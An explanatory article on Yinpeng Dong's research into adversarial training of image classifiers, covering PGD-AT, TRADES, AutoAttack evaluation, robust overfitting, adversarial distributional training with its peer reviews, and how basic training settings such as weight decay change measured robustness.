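# Yinpeng Dong's research on adversarial training and its failure modes

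## How adversarial training works and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool by training it on inputs deliberately altered to mislead it. Most research on the method concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An ordinary classifier can label nearly every picture in a test set correctly and still get all of them wrong after changes that a person would hardly notice. Adversarial training removes part of this weakness, but it makes training many times slower and somewhat reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures.

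Yinpeng Dong worked on adversarial training as a doctoral student under Jun Zhu at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and coauthored three papers on how it works and where it fails. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) trained models against a learned distribution of perturbations for each image. Dong and Zhijie Deng contributed equally as first authors. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured how much basic training settings affect the results. Tianyu Pang led that paper, presented at ICLR 2021, and Dong was third author. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, presented at ICLR 2022, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) looked to the training labels for the cause of one failure. Dong has been an assistant professor at the College of AI since February 2025 and is also assistant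 to the dean, according to Tsinghua University's official profile page, *Yinpeng DONG*.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. The usual limit on the change is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the most that any pixel's value may change. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the usual budget is 8, so a pixel with the value 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. All the pixels can change at once, some up and others down.

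Researchers pick budgets small enough that the right answer should stay the same, so a picture of a frog still shows a frog. Resistance to such small changes is a narrow kind of robustness, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient in *RobustBench*, a paper describing a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. A model that has it may still fail on a rotated picture or one with shifted colours.

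### One training step of PGD-AT

The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it as a minimization with a maximization inside it. For n training images the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

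θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its label, δ for the perturbation, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right label. The condition under "max" is the budget, which limits each entry of δ to at most ε in size. The attacker solves the inner problem, and the trainer solves the outer one by finding weights that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed perturbation.

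Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so PGD-AT approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each batch of images, typically 128, the program freezes the weights and shifts every pixel by a random amount within the budget. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, and moves every pixel a fixed distance in that direction. If a pixel has left the budget, the program puts it back on the edge (this is the "projection"). It repeats the gradient step and projection several times, then unfreezes the weights, computes the loss on only the attacked images with their original labels, and updates the weights to lower it.

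With a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a pixel might start at a random offset of +3. If increasing the offset raises the loss, the first step moves it to +5 and the second to +7. A third step would take it to +9, outside the budget, so the projection clips it to +8. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign, in which case the next step moves it back to +6. Going from −8 to +8 takes eight steps of this size, so in PGD-10, the ten-step version that Dong's papers often use, any pixel can reach either edge from any start.

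All this is expensive. Ten attack steps mean ten gradient computations before the one that updates the weights.

Danskin's theorem, from optimization, implies that updating the weights on the attacked images is a sound way to lower the worst-case loss if the attack has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for real networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training. PGD might also stop at a poor local maximum and miss much worse perturbations nearby. To check, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a model robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that uses only gradients.

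### TRADES

PGD-AT has no separate term for clean images. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave them one. They split the errors a model makes under attack into those it would make anyway and those on images that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the line where its answer changes. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

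$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\,\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i')\big)\Big\}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, and it compares the model's prediction on the clean image with its prediction on the attacked one. PGD again does the maximizing, but the attack now looks for the largest change in the prediction, whatever the label happens to be. In PGD-AT the label enters both the attack and the update on attacked images, while in TRADES it enters only the clean term. (The second term therefore works on unlabelled pictures too.)

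The weight β controls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean images. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

They also built a toy example in which accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict. Points lie on a line divided into bands of width ε, and the correct label alternates from band to band. A classifier that labels every clean point correctly fails on every point under attack, while one that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The conflict arises because points with opposite labels lie within the attack's perturbation budget of each other, and the example doesn't show whether photographs are arranged this way.

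### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack, and it depends heavily on which attack is used. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes one big step. It fell to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

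True robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore estimate it with attacks, but when one attack fails on an image, a better one might still succeed. Every measured robust accuracy is thus an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack gives a loose bound that makes the model look more robust than it is.

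PGD can be a weak attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to its fixed step size and the standard cross-entropy loss. The fixed step size makes the outcome depend on a number the evaluator has to choose. The loss causes trouble when a model gives the right class a probability very close to 1, because the gradient then shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to move in. Multiplying a model's raw output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its answers. Against one published defence whose gradients had vanished this way, a PGD variant using cross-entropy left 79.7% of test images correctly classified, while other attacks left only about 40%.

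Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune:

- PGD with a step size that halves itself when progress stalls, on the cross-entropy loss
- the same PGD on a new loss, which divides the lead of the correct class over its rival by another difference between scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer
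- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random square-shaped changes

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published models with deterministic outputs. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, it gave a figure 0.03 points higher than the original paper, which had used an attack that needed far more computation. The figures for the best-known methods fell relatively little. The PGD-AT model of Mądry and colleagues went from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%, and TRADES from 56.4% to 53.1%. For PGD-AT at least, the conjecture about gradient attacks was roughly right, though many rival methods differ by less than three points.

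AutoAttack became the standard test because it combines attacks with and without gradients, has no settings to tune, and almost always improves on a defence's original evaluation. Croce and colleagues gave these reasons for basing the RobustBench leaderboard on it. They exclude certain kinds of model, such as those with random components, because no standard attack evaluates them reliably. AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even among the models they admit. It measured one model's robust accuracy at 18.5%, but rerunning Square Attack from 30 random starts cut that to 7.4%. So they also invite adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence.

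### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that training for longer hurts in adversarial training, though it rarely does in ordinary deep learning. They named the effect robust overfitting: robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues, while robust accuracy on the training images still rises. In their CIFAR-10 run with PGD-AT, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, the size of the weight updates, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with a budget of 4, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Robust overfitting also occurred with TRADES. Researchers therefore now distinguish the best checkpoint, the saved model with the highest robust accuracy during training, from the final one.

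A simple fix is to stop training early and keep the best checkpoint. Under the same 20-step PGD attack, early-stopped PGD-AT reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of virtually all recent improvements on PGD-AT. They also found that the TRADES figure depended on an early checkpoint. When they ran the public code to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Part of the apparent advantage of TRADES over older PGD-AT results therefore came from when each group stopped training. Croce and Hein's tests support this, with AutoAttack giving 53.4% for a PGD-AT model from Rice and colleagues and 53.1% for TRADES.

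Choosing the best checkpoint by its test-set performance is a mild form of cheating. To check how much it mattered, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used those to decide when to stop. On a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% when they used the test set. They also tried the usual remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights and several ways of varying the training images, but none did better by itself than stopping early. Only adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier gave a clear further gain, to 59.8%, and that also required choosing the right checkpoint.

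Pang and colleagues noticed that the PGD-AT models of Rice and colleagues were much more robust than the original ones of Mądry and colleagues, even without early stopping, and looked for the reason in the training settings. They said they were concerned that a benchmark may unfairly undervalue effective ideas if it runs each method with whatever settings its developers chose. The memorization paper first examines whether a network can fit attacked images with random labels, and then examines the cause of robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues had documented but left largely unexplained.

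### What the authors say is at stake

All three papers present adversarial examples as a security problem or adversarial training as a defence against attack. Dong and colleagues describe the problem most fully in the 2020 paper, where they write that such attacks could do harm in autonomous driving, healthcare and finance, and that this vulnerability could lower public confidence in machine learning.

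In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a normally trained network classified 94.8% of clean images correctly but none under a 20-step PGD attack. PGD-AT raised accuracy under attack to 50.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 86.9%. For a system that is seldom attacked, about eight more errors per hundred clean images outweigh the gain in robustness. They acknowledge that their new method also has lower clean accuracy than standard training. *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), still lists such trade-offs among the field's four main challenges.

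According to the impact statement, a more robust classifier would also make it harder for people to protect their privacy with adversarial examples, for instance by altering their photographs so that a recognition system they never agreed to cannot identify them.

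## Training against a distribution of attacks

### Robustness to one attack only

A network can learn to resist the attack it trains on and stay nearly defenceless against others. This failure was the starting point of Dong and colleagues' 2020 paper. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It classified 79.86% of test images correctly under FGSM but only 0.12% under 20-step PGD with the same budget of 8. They think gradient masking, in which the gradients stop pointing towards harmful perturbations that still exist, probably causes such failures.

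Feature scattering, a 2019 defence, fails less obviously. Its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 70.85%, compared with 50.03% for PGD-AT. Dong and colleagues then attacked the network's internal features, using images from other classes as targets and trying 200 targets per image. Feature scattering's accuracy fell to 37.45%, while PGD-AT's was almost unchanged at 50.46%.

PGD-AT held up under every attack they tried, but they suspected that PGD explores too little of the space inside the budget. Even from random starting points, its results for one image tend to lie close together. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the budget allows two perturbed copies of an image to be at most about 3.5 apart. Against a normally trained network, copies from repeated PGD runs were 1.56 apart on average, while copies drawn from a distribution learned by their own method were 1.95 apart.

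### The objective and the entropy term

That method, adversarial distributional training (ADT), replaces the single worst perturbation in the PGD-AT objective with a probability distribution over perturbations, one for each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{p_i\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta_i\sim p_i}\big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)\big]$$

𝒫 is the set of distributions that lie entirely within the budget, and 𝔼 is the average over perturbations drawn from one of them. The attacker now picks the distribution with the highest average loss.

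So far, ADT is equivalent to PGD-AT. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the attacker does best by putting all the probability on the single worst perturbation. Suppose an image had only two possible perturbations, with losses of 3 and 2. An even split between them gives an average loss of 2.5, but always choosing the first gives 3.

Dong and colleagues therefore reward the attacker for spreading out. The inner problem becomes

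$$\max_{p_i\in\mathcal{P}}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta_i\sim p_i}\big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)\big]+\lambda\,H(p_i)\Big\},\qquad H(p_i)=-\mathbb{E}_{\delta_i\sim p_i}\big[\log p_i(\delta_i)\big]$$

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and λ sets its weight. In the example with two perturbations, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 and a single point has none. With λ = 1 the even split now scores 3.19 and beats the 3 of the single point. The best choice gives the worse perturbation a probability of 0.73. Over a continuous range of perturbations, entropy falls without limit as a distribution narrows to a point, so full collapse never pays. If λ is too large, though, the attacker spreads out so much that its perturbations rarely fool the network. Most of the experiments use λ = 0.01.

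### The explicit version

No program can search through all distributions, so each version of ADT restricts the attacker to a family with adjustable parameters. The explicit version, ADT-EXP, draws the change to each pixel value from the formula

$$\delta=\epsilon\cdot\tanh(\mu+\sigma r)$$

Here r is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and the attack learns μ and σ. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and each has its own μ and σ. The output of tanh is always between −1 and 1, so the change stays within the budget without a projection step. With ε = 8, μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, r values of −1, 0 and 1 change the pixel value by about 3.7, 6.1 and 7.2 on the scale of 0 to 255.

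For each image in a batch, the program draws five sets of random numbers r and computes the loss on the five perturbed copies. Once r is drawn, the perturbation δ depends only on μ and σ, so the program can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each. It averages the gradients over the five copies and adjusts μ and σ to increase the loss. After seven such steps, it updates the classifier's weights on perturbations from the resulting distribution.

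The entropy has an exact formula here. For each pixel value, the part that depends on μ and σ is

$$\log\sigma+\log\big(1-\tanh^2(\mu+\sigma r)\big)$$

The log σ term rewards a wide spread. The second term penalizes a collapse at the edge of the budget, which can happen even when σ is large. If μ rises to 3 and σ stays at 0.5, the same three draws give nearly identical perturbations of 7.89, 7.96 and 7.99. For r = 0, the second term drops from −0.87 to −4.62.

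ADT-EXP draws each pixel value independently, so its distributions cannot represent correlations between pixels. Dong and colleagues accepted this to keep the computation simple. Even so, training with k draws per step is about k times slower than PGD-AT with the same number of steps. With five draws, one pass through CIFAR-10 took nearly five times as long.

### Two versions with a generator network

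ADT-EXP learns the parameters μ and σ from scratch for every image. To avoid this, ADT-EXP-AM (AM stands for "amortized") trains a second network, a generator, to output them for any image. The generator takes the image together with the gradients of the loss at the clean image and at its FGSM example, because earlier researchers had found that the image alone gave poor results. Training draws one sample per image, then updates both networks simultaneously, the generator to raise the objective and the classifier to lower it.

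In ADT-IMP-AM, the implicit version, a generator takes the image, the same gradients and 64 random numbers and outputs a perturbation directly, without a formula for the distribution. New random numbers produce a new perturbation, and pixels can vary together in whatever patterns the generator learns. Because there is no formula, the program cannot compute the entropy, so it maximizes a lower bound on it. A third network learns to recover the random numbers from the perturbation. If the generator always produced the same perturbation, recovery would be impossible, so rewarding successful recovery keeps the perturbations varied.

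Both generator versions trained nearly twice as fast as PGD-AT.

### What Theorem 1 assumes

Danskin's theorem, which justifies the weight updates in PGD-AT, requires the attacker's options to form a compact set. Roughly, this means that any sequence of options has a subsequence that converges to an option in the set. The perturbations within a budget form a compact set, but distributions over them may not, because a sequence of densities can form ever sharper spikes without converging to any density in the set.

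Theorem 1 of Dong and colleagues extends the result to distributions under two assumptions. The objective must change smoothly with the weights, as for PGD-AT, and the densities must be bounded and equicontinuous, meaning that a single limit on how abruptly a density can change applies to all of them. If there is also a single worst distribution, the gradient computed at that distribution is the gradient of the worst-case objective.

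ADT-EXP satisfies the theorem's assumption about densities if μ and σ stay within fixed limits, but the authors could not prove that ADT-IMP-AM does. The theorem also assumes that the attacker has found the best distribution, which none of the three versions guarantees. The generator versions do not try to solve the attacker's problem before each weight update. So the theorem supports the direction of the updates in an idealized form of ADT, and the evidence for better robustness comes from experiments.

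### Results on CIFAR-10

Dong and colleagues tested each model with six attacks and counted an image as robust only if the model classified it correctly under all six. By this measure, overall robust accuracy was 48.26% for PGD-AT and 50.56% for ADT-EXP, with almost identical clean accuracy. ADT-EXP-AM reached 50.04% and ADT-IMP-AM 49.81%, both with clean accuracy about one point higher than PGD-AT's. On CIFAR-100, ADT-EXP raised overall robust accuracy from 24.49% to 27.13%.

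ADT also works with other losses. With the TRADES loss, a larger network and the trade-off weight β set to 6, ADT-EXP raised overall robust accuracy from 52.64% to 54.21% and clean accuracy from 84.02% to 84.66%. Both accuracies also rose at β = 1, so ADT did more than trade clean accuracy for robustness.

Dong and his coauthors attribute ADT's gain to the diversity of its perturbations, which they say flattens the loss around each image. A stronger attack does not explain the gain, because a PGD-AT model classified 49.97% of images correctly when attacked with the explicit distributions and 50.03% under 20-step PGD. Nearly all of the flattening already occurs with PGD-AT. On 1,000 test images, the researchers' measure of curvature averaged 1.83 for a normally trained network, 0.024 for PGD-AT and 0.018 for ADT-EXP.

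They also checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone. If ADT had merely hidden the gradients, SPSA should have lowered accuracy more than attacks that rely on them. ADT-EXP kept 56.27% accuracy against SPSA in its strongest setting, compared with 51.69% against 100-step PGD.

### The NeurIPS reviews

Reviewer 1 of the paper by Dong and colleagues called the empirical results its biggest flaw. The reviewer thought the PGD-AT baseline looked weaker than published models, including those of Rice and colleagues, and found it hard to tell without repeated trials whether the differences were meaningful.

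In response, the authors retrained everything with the settings of Rice and colleagues, which included early stopping and a different weight decay. Dong and colleagues included the results in the published paper:

| Method | Clean, main test | PGD-100, main test | Clean, Rice settings | PGD-100, Rice settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.91% | 49.40% | 86.41% | 54.20% |
| ADT-EXP | 86.89% | 51.69% | 86.49% | 55.01% |
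| ADT-EXP-AM | 87.82% | 51.26% | 87.27% | 54.58% |
| ADT-IMP-AM | 88.00% | 51.23% | 87.38% | 54.43% |

When the models were retrained with better settings and a larger network (WRN-34-10 instead of WRN-28-10), ADT-EXP's advantage over PGD-AT under 100-step PGD shrank from 2.29 points to 0.81. The generator versions of ADT gained only 0.38 and 0.23 points. The better settings may have provided some of the robustness that ADT added in the main test, but the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the larger network. Together, the two changes raised PGD-AT's accuracy by 4.80 points, about twice what ADT had added.

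The authors also repeated the main test three times. Under 100-step PGD, robust accuracy averaged 49.34% for PGD-AT and 51.89% for ADT-EXP, with standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.22, so the original gain is unlikely to be due to chance. If models trained with the settings of Rice and colleagues vary as much, the gain of 0.81 points is probably real too, but those of 0.38 and 0.23 could easily be noise. Three runs may understate the variation, since ADT-EXP-AM averaged 52.45% in them, more than a point above its figure in the published table. Reviewer 1 raised the paper's score by one but would have preferred 95% confidence intervals.

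Reviewer 2 objected that ADT, too, trains against only one attack, although that attack works on distributions instead of single perturbations. The authors agreed but argued that its examples are more varied. They couldn't rule out that someone would find an attack that defeats ADT. The reviewer also asked whether the attack that exposed feature scattering existed when that defence came out. It did not, so ADT had the benefit of hindsight in that comparison. Reviewer 2 remained unsure how ADT would fare against new attacks but recommended acceptance, because the same doubt applies to the whole field.

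Reviewer 4 noticed that ADT-EXP-AM did well even with λ = 0, when the distribution should collapse. The reviewer suggested that a generator shared across all images might never fully collapse, and that only ADT-EXP could show the effect of the entropy term. The authors answered that the model without entropy reached about 50%, similar to PGD-AT, and that the entropy term added more than two points. They promised results for ADT-EXP at several values of λ, but the published test covers only ADT-EXP-AM, whose robustness rose with λ and then fell when λ became too large.

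Dong and colleagues also trained a classifier with L2L, a method whose generator produces one perturbation per image instead of a distribution. The classifier reached 47.14% accuracy under 100-step PGD, about four points lower than either generator version of ADT. They could not reproduce the published L2L results and used their own training settings, so this baseline may be weaker than it should be.

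According to the meta-review of Dong and colleagues' paper, the new comparison answered the criticism of the baseline well, and all the reviewers considered ADT an interesting and significant addition.

### An independent test with AutoAttack

The six attacks in the main test did not include AutoAttack. Phan, Le and colleagues (2022) ran it on ADT in *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness*, and the ranking reversed. On ResNet-18, a smaller network, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.00% for PGD-AT, 45.80% for ADT-EXP and 44.50% for ADT-EXP-AM. All three had clean accuracy between 83% and 84.2%.

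This counts against ADT, but there are reasons for caution. Phan and colleagues were proposing a rival method, which scored highest, at 49.94%. Their table marks the PGD-AT and TRADES results as either copied from Pang and colleagues or reproduced, but leaves the ADT results unmarked. ADT-EXP also has exactly the same accuracy under 200-step PGD as under AutoAttack, while PGD-AT loses 3.2 points between the two. However, Phan and colleagues say they used the same training settings for all methods, taken from Pang and colleagues. The evidence comparing ADT with a well-tuned baseline is therefore a gain of less than one point reported by its developers and a loss of more than three reported by Phan and colleagues.

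Like ADT, Phan and colleagues' method adds an entropy term, and the solution is a distribution around each image in which a perturbation becomes exponentially more likely as its loss rises. ADT fits a tanh formula or a generator to this distribution, whereas Phan and colleagues move several perturbed copies of the image toward higher loss at once, with a repulsion term that keeps them apart. They cite ADT as earlier work but derive their method from distributionally robust optimization.

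### Later training against distributions

Distributionally robust optimization trains a model on the worst data distribution within some distance of the real one. Reviewer 3 asked for a discussion of such work, and Dong and colleagues replied in the published paper that ADT keeps the data distribution fixed and seeks a separate distribution of perturbations for each input. Much of the later work on images uses distributionally robust optimization, usually measuring distance with the Wasserstein metric, which is based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

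Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, criticize PGD-AT and TRADES for perturbing each image independently. Their framework includes both methods as special cases. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, call ADT conceptually close to their own work, but their method extends TRADES and uses Wasserstein distances instead of entropy. Their attacker's perturbations are limited to a root mean square of 8 over the whole data set, so it can change some images by more than 8 and leave others alone. They trained an existing TRADES network against this attacker for up to 20 more passes through the data. Its accuracy rose from 42.99% to 50.53% under the new attack and from 57.05% to 59.99% under ordinary 20-step PGD. But for three networks originally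 trained on extra data, ordinary robust accuracy fell by between 1.43 and 3.05 points.

In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also use the Wasserstein framework. They account for error from the limited training sample as well as for the attack, and report that this significantly reduces robust overfitting.

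Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to language models in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. Their distribution covers whole prompts and responses, while ADT's covers small changes to one input. They argue that models remain vulnerable to simple tricks, such as putting a request in the past tense, because the training prompts cover too little of what people might write. So they draw varied, realistic prompts from a second language model and combine them with adversarial training.

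*DACE* (2026), which trains a language model against an attacker that is also learning, uses entropy more as ADT does. The attacker earns a reward when a new attack makes the mix of strategies in an archive more even, which raises its entropy. This increase shrinks as the archive grows, so the method divides it by the largest increase that any single new attack could bring. An attack of the rarest kind therefore earns close to the full reward however long training has run, though a failed attack earns half as much for its novelty as a successful one.

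## How much basic training settings change the result

### A contradiction between published comparisons

By the autumn of 2020, published comparisons of PGD-AT and TRADES contradicted one another. Zhang and colleagues had found TRADES more robust in 2019. Rice and colleagues then matched TRADES with early-stopped PGD-AT, but Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, found TRADES ahead again. In their ICLR slides, Pang and colleagues concluded that none of the groups was wrong. The groups had used different amounts of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the network's weights a little at every training step. Zhang and colleagues used 0.0002 for both methods, and Gowal and colleagues used 0.0005 for both. In the comparison by Rice and colleagues, PGD-AT had 0.0005 and TRADES had 0.0002.

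"Bag of Tricks" reproduces the contradiction. With a weight decay of 0.0002 for both methods, Pang and colleagues measured an AutoAttack accuracy of 50.94% for TRADES and 48.72% for PGD-AT. With 0.0005 for both, TRADES led again, 53.83% to 52.19%. But PGD-AT at 0.0005 beats TRADES at 0.0002 by 1.25 percentage points, so comparing those two models would wrongly suggest that PGD-AT is the better method.

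Adversarial training methods often differed in their basic settings. Pang and colleagues collected the settings of 21 methods for CIFAR-10 from the papers and their code. Four methods used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, and training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs (passes through the training images). Pang, Dong and others had earlier developed one of the four methods with the lowest weight decay.

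To measure the effect of each setting, they started from settings close to those of Rice and colleagues and changed one at a time. They trained with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 and no extra images. Most runs used ResNet-18 or the larger WRN-34-10, a "wide residual network" with 34 layers and ten times the usual width. Each run lasted 110 epochs, and they cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 105. They kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy and tested it with PGD-10 and usually AutoAttack.

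### Weight decay

In plain gradient descent, each training step changes a weight w as follows:

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,(g+\lambda w)=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\eta g$$

Here η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to w, and λ is the weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, every step multiplies the weight by 0.99999 before the gradient moves it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one epoch at batch size 128 takes 391 steps. Over 100 epochs, a weight with no gradient would shrink to 68% of its starting size. With λ = 0.0005, it would shrink to 14%. Real training differs because momentum strengthens the decay and the loss gradient makes useful weights larger again, but the difference between the two values of λ still matters.

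Pang and colleagues obtained these results with PGD-AT on WRN-34-10 and on WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide:

| Network | Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
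| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

The abstract gives the effect as more than 7%, measured with PGD-10. Under AutoAttack, the effect is 5.8 points on the smaller network and 5.7 on the larger. Both are still far larger than the differences people were arguing about. The six leading published models that Pang and colleagues list from the AutoAttack benchmark, all trained without extra data, were within 0.9 points of one another.

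Clean accuracy on WRN-34-10 changed by less than 0.3 points, so a researcher who tuned weight decay on unaltered images would have had no reason to prefer 0.0005. Rice and colleagues had varied weight decay under attack, but only in tenfold steps from 0.0005 upwards, which left out the lower values that 13 of the 21 methods used.

With low weight decay, the networks learned faster at first but robust overfitting began sooner. To check whether earlier overfitting explained all of the lost robustness, Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45, just before the low-decay networks began to overfit. These networks reached the same clean accuracy as the one trained with a weight decay of 0.0005 but were still less robust. In cross-sections, the decision boundary of the network trained at 0.0005 was farther from the images, which may explain the difference.

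Gowal and colleagues, at DeepMind, got a different result in a similar test. On WRN-28-10, a slightly shallower network, robust accuracy was 50.72% with a weight decay of 0.0001 and 50.80% with 0.0005, which is well within the noise. It dropped to 45.74% with no weight decay and to 47.61% with 0.005. They used a set of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack. Like Pang and colleagues, they kept the best checkpoint and held the learning rate at 0.1 for the first 100 epochs. Each group discusses the other's study, but neither explains the discrepancy. Both groups find that 0.0005 is a good value, and Gowal and colleagues show that some weight decay is necessary. But the loss of almost six points that Pang and colleagues found at 0.0001 may depend on details of the setup that nobody has identified.

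### The other settings

The table shows how many percentage points WRN-34-10's accuracy changed when Pang and colleagues altered one setting. The baseline in every row except the first is their default model with a weight decay of 0.0005.

| Change | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | +0.20 | +7.15 | +5.76 |
| Batch size from 128 to 512, same learning rate | +0.22 | −6.43 | not reported |
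| Batch size from 128 to 512, learning rate × 4 | +0.40 | −1.11 | not reported |
| Adam instead of gradient descent with momentum | −5.07 | −4.06 | −5.67 |
| Stopping the training attack early | +2.74 | −0.19 | −2.38 |
| Batch normalization in eval mode during attacks | +1.31 | −0.56 | −0.26 |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | +0.02 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Softplus instead of ReLU | +0.53 | −0.16 | +0.51 |
| Learning-rate warm-up over 10 epochs | +0.28 | −0.29 | −0.23 |

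Batch size affects robustness mainly through the learning rate. A batch four times as large means a quarter as many updates per epoch, and quadrupling the learning rate recovers most of the lost robustness.

The optimizer Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and its variant AdamW did much worse than gradient descent with momentum. But Pang and colleagues report only one initial learning rate for each, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Two other variants of gradient descent, Nesterov momentum and gradient centralization, made little difference.

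Some methods weaken the training attack to preserve clean accuracy. The one in the table stops attacking an image soon after the network misclassifies it. This raised clean accuracy by almost three points. Robustness barely fell under PGD-10 but fell by 2.4 points under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD-10 alone would have missed most of the loss. Gradually increasing the perturbation budget over the first 10 to 20 epochs had little effect under either attack.

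Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and variance. In train mode it computes these statistics from the current batch, and in eval mode it uses running averages. Adversarial training can use either mode when crafting adversarial examples. Across six architectures, eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by no more than 0.34 points in either direction. Pang and colleagues also prefer eval mode because train mode records statistics from every intermediate attack step, which blurs the averages that the network later uses on test images.

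Label smoothing moves some of the target probability from the labelled class to the other classes, about a fifth of it at a smoothing of 0.2. It helped a little on both networks. On ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.51% to 49.24% at a smoothing of 0.3, then fell to 48.83% at 0.4. Label smoothing can cause gradient masking, so Pang and colleagues also tested it with 1,000-step PGD, using a loss based on the gap between class scores. Under that attack, the best gain on ResNet-18 was about 0.4 points, and a smoothing of 0.4 was slightly worse than none. Gowal and colleagues found no clear pattern with label smoothing and called its effects minor.

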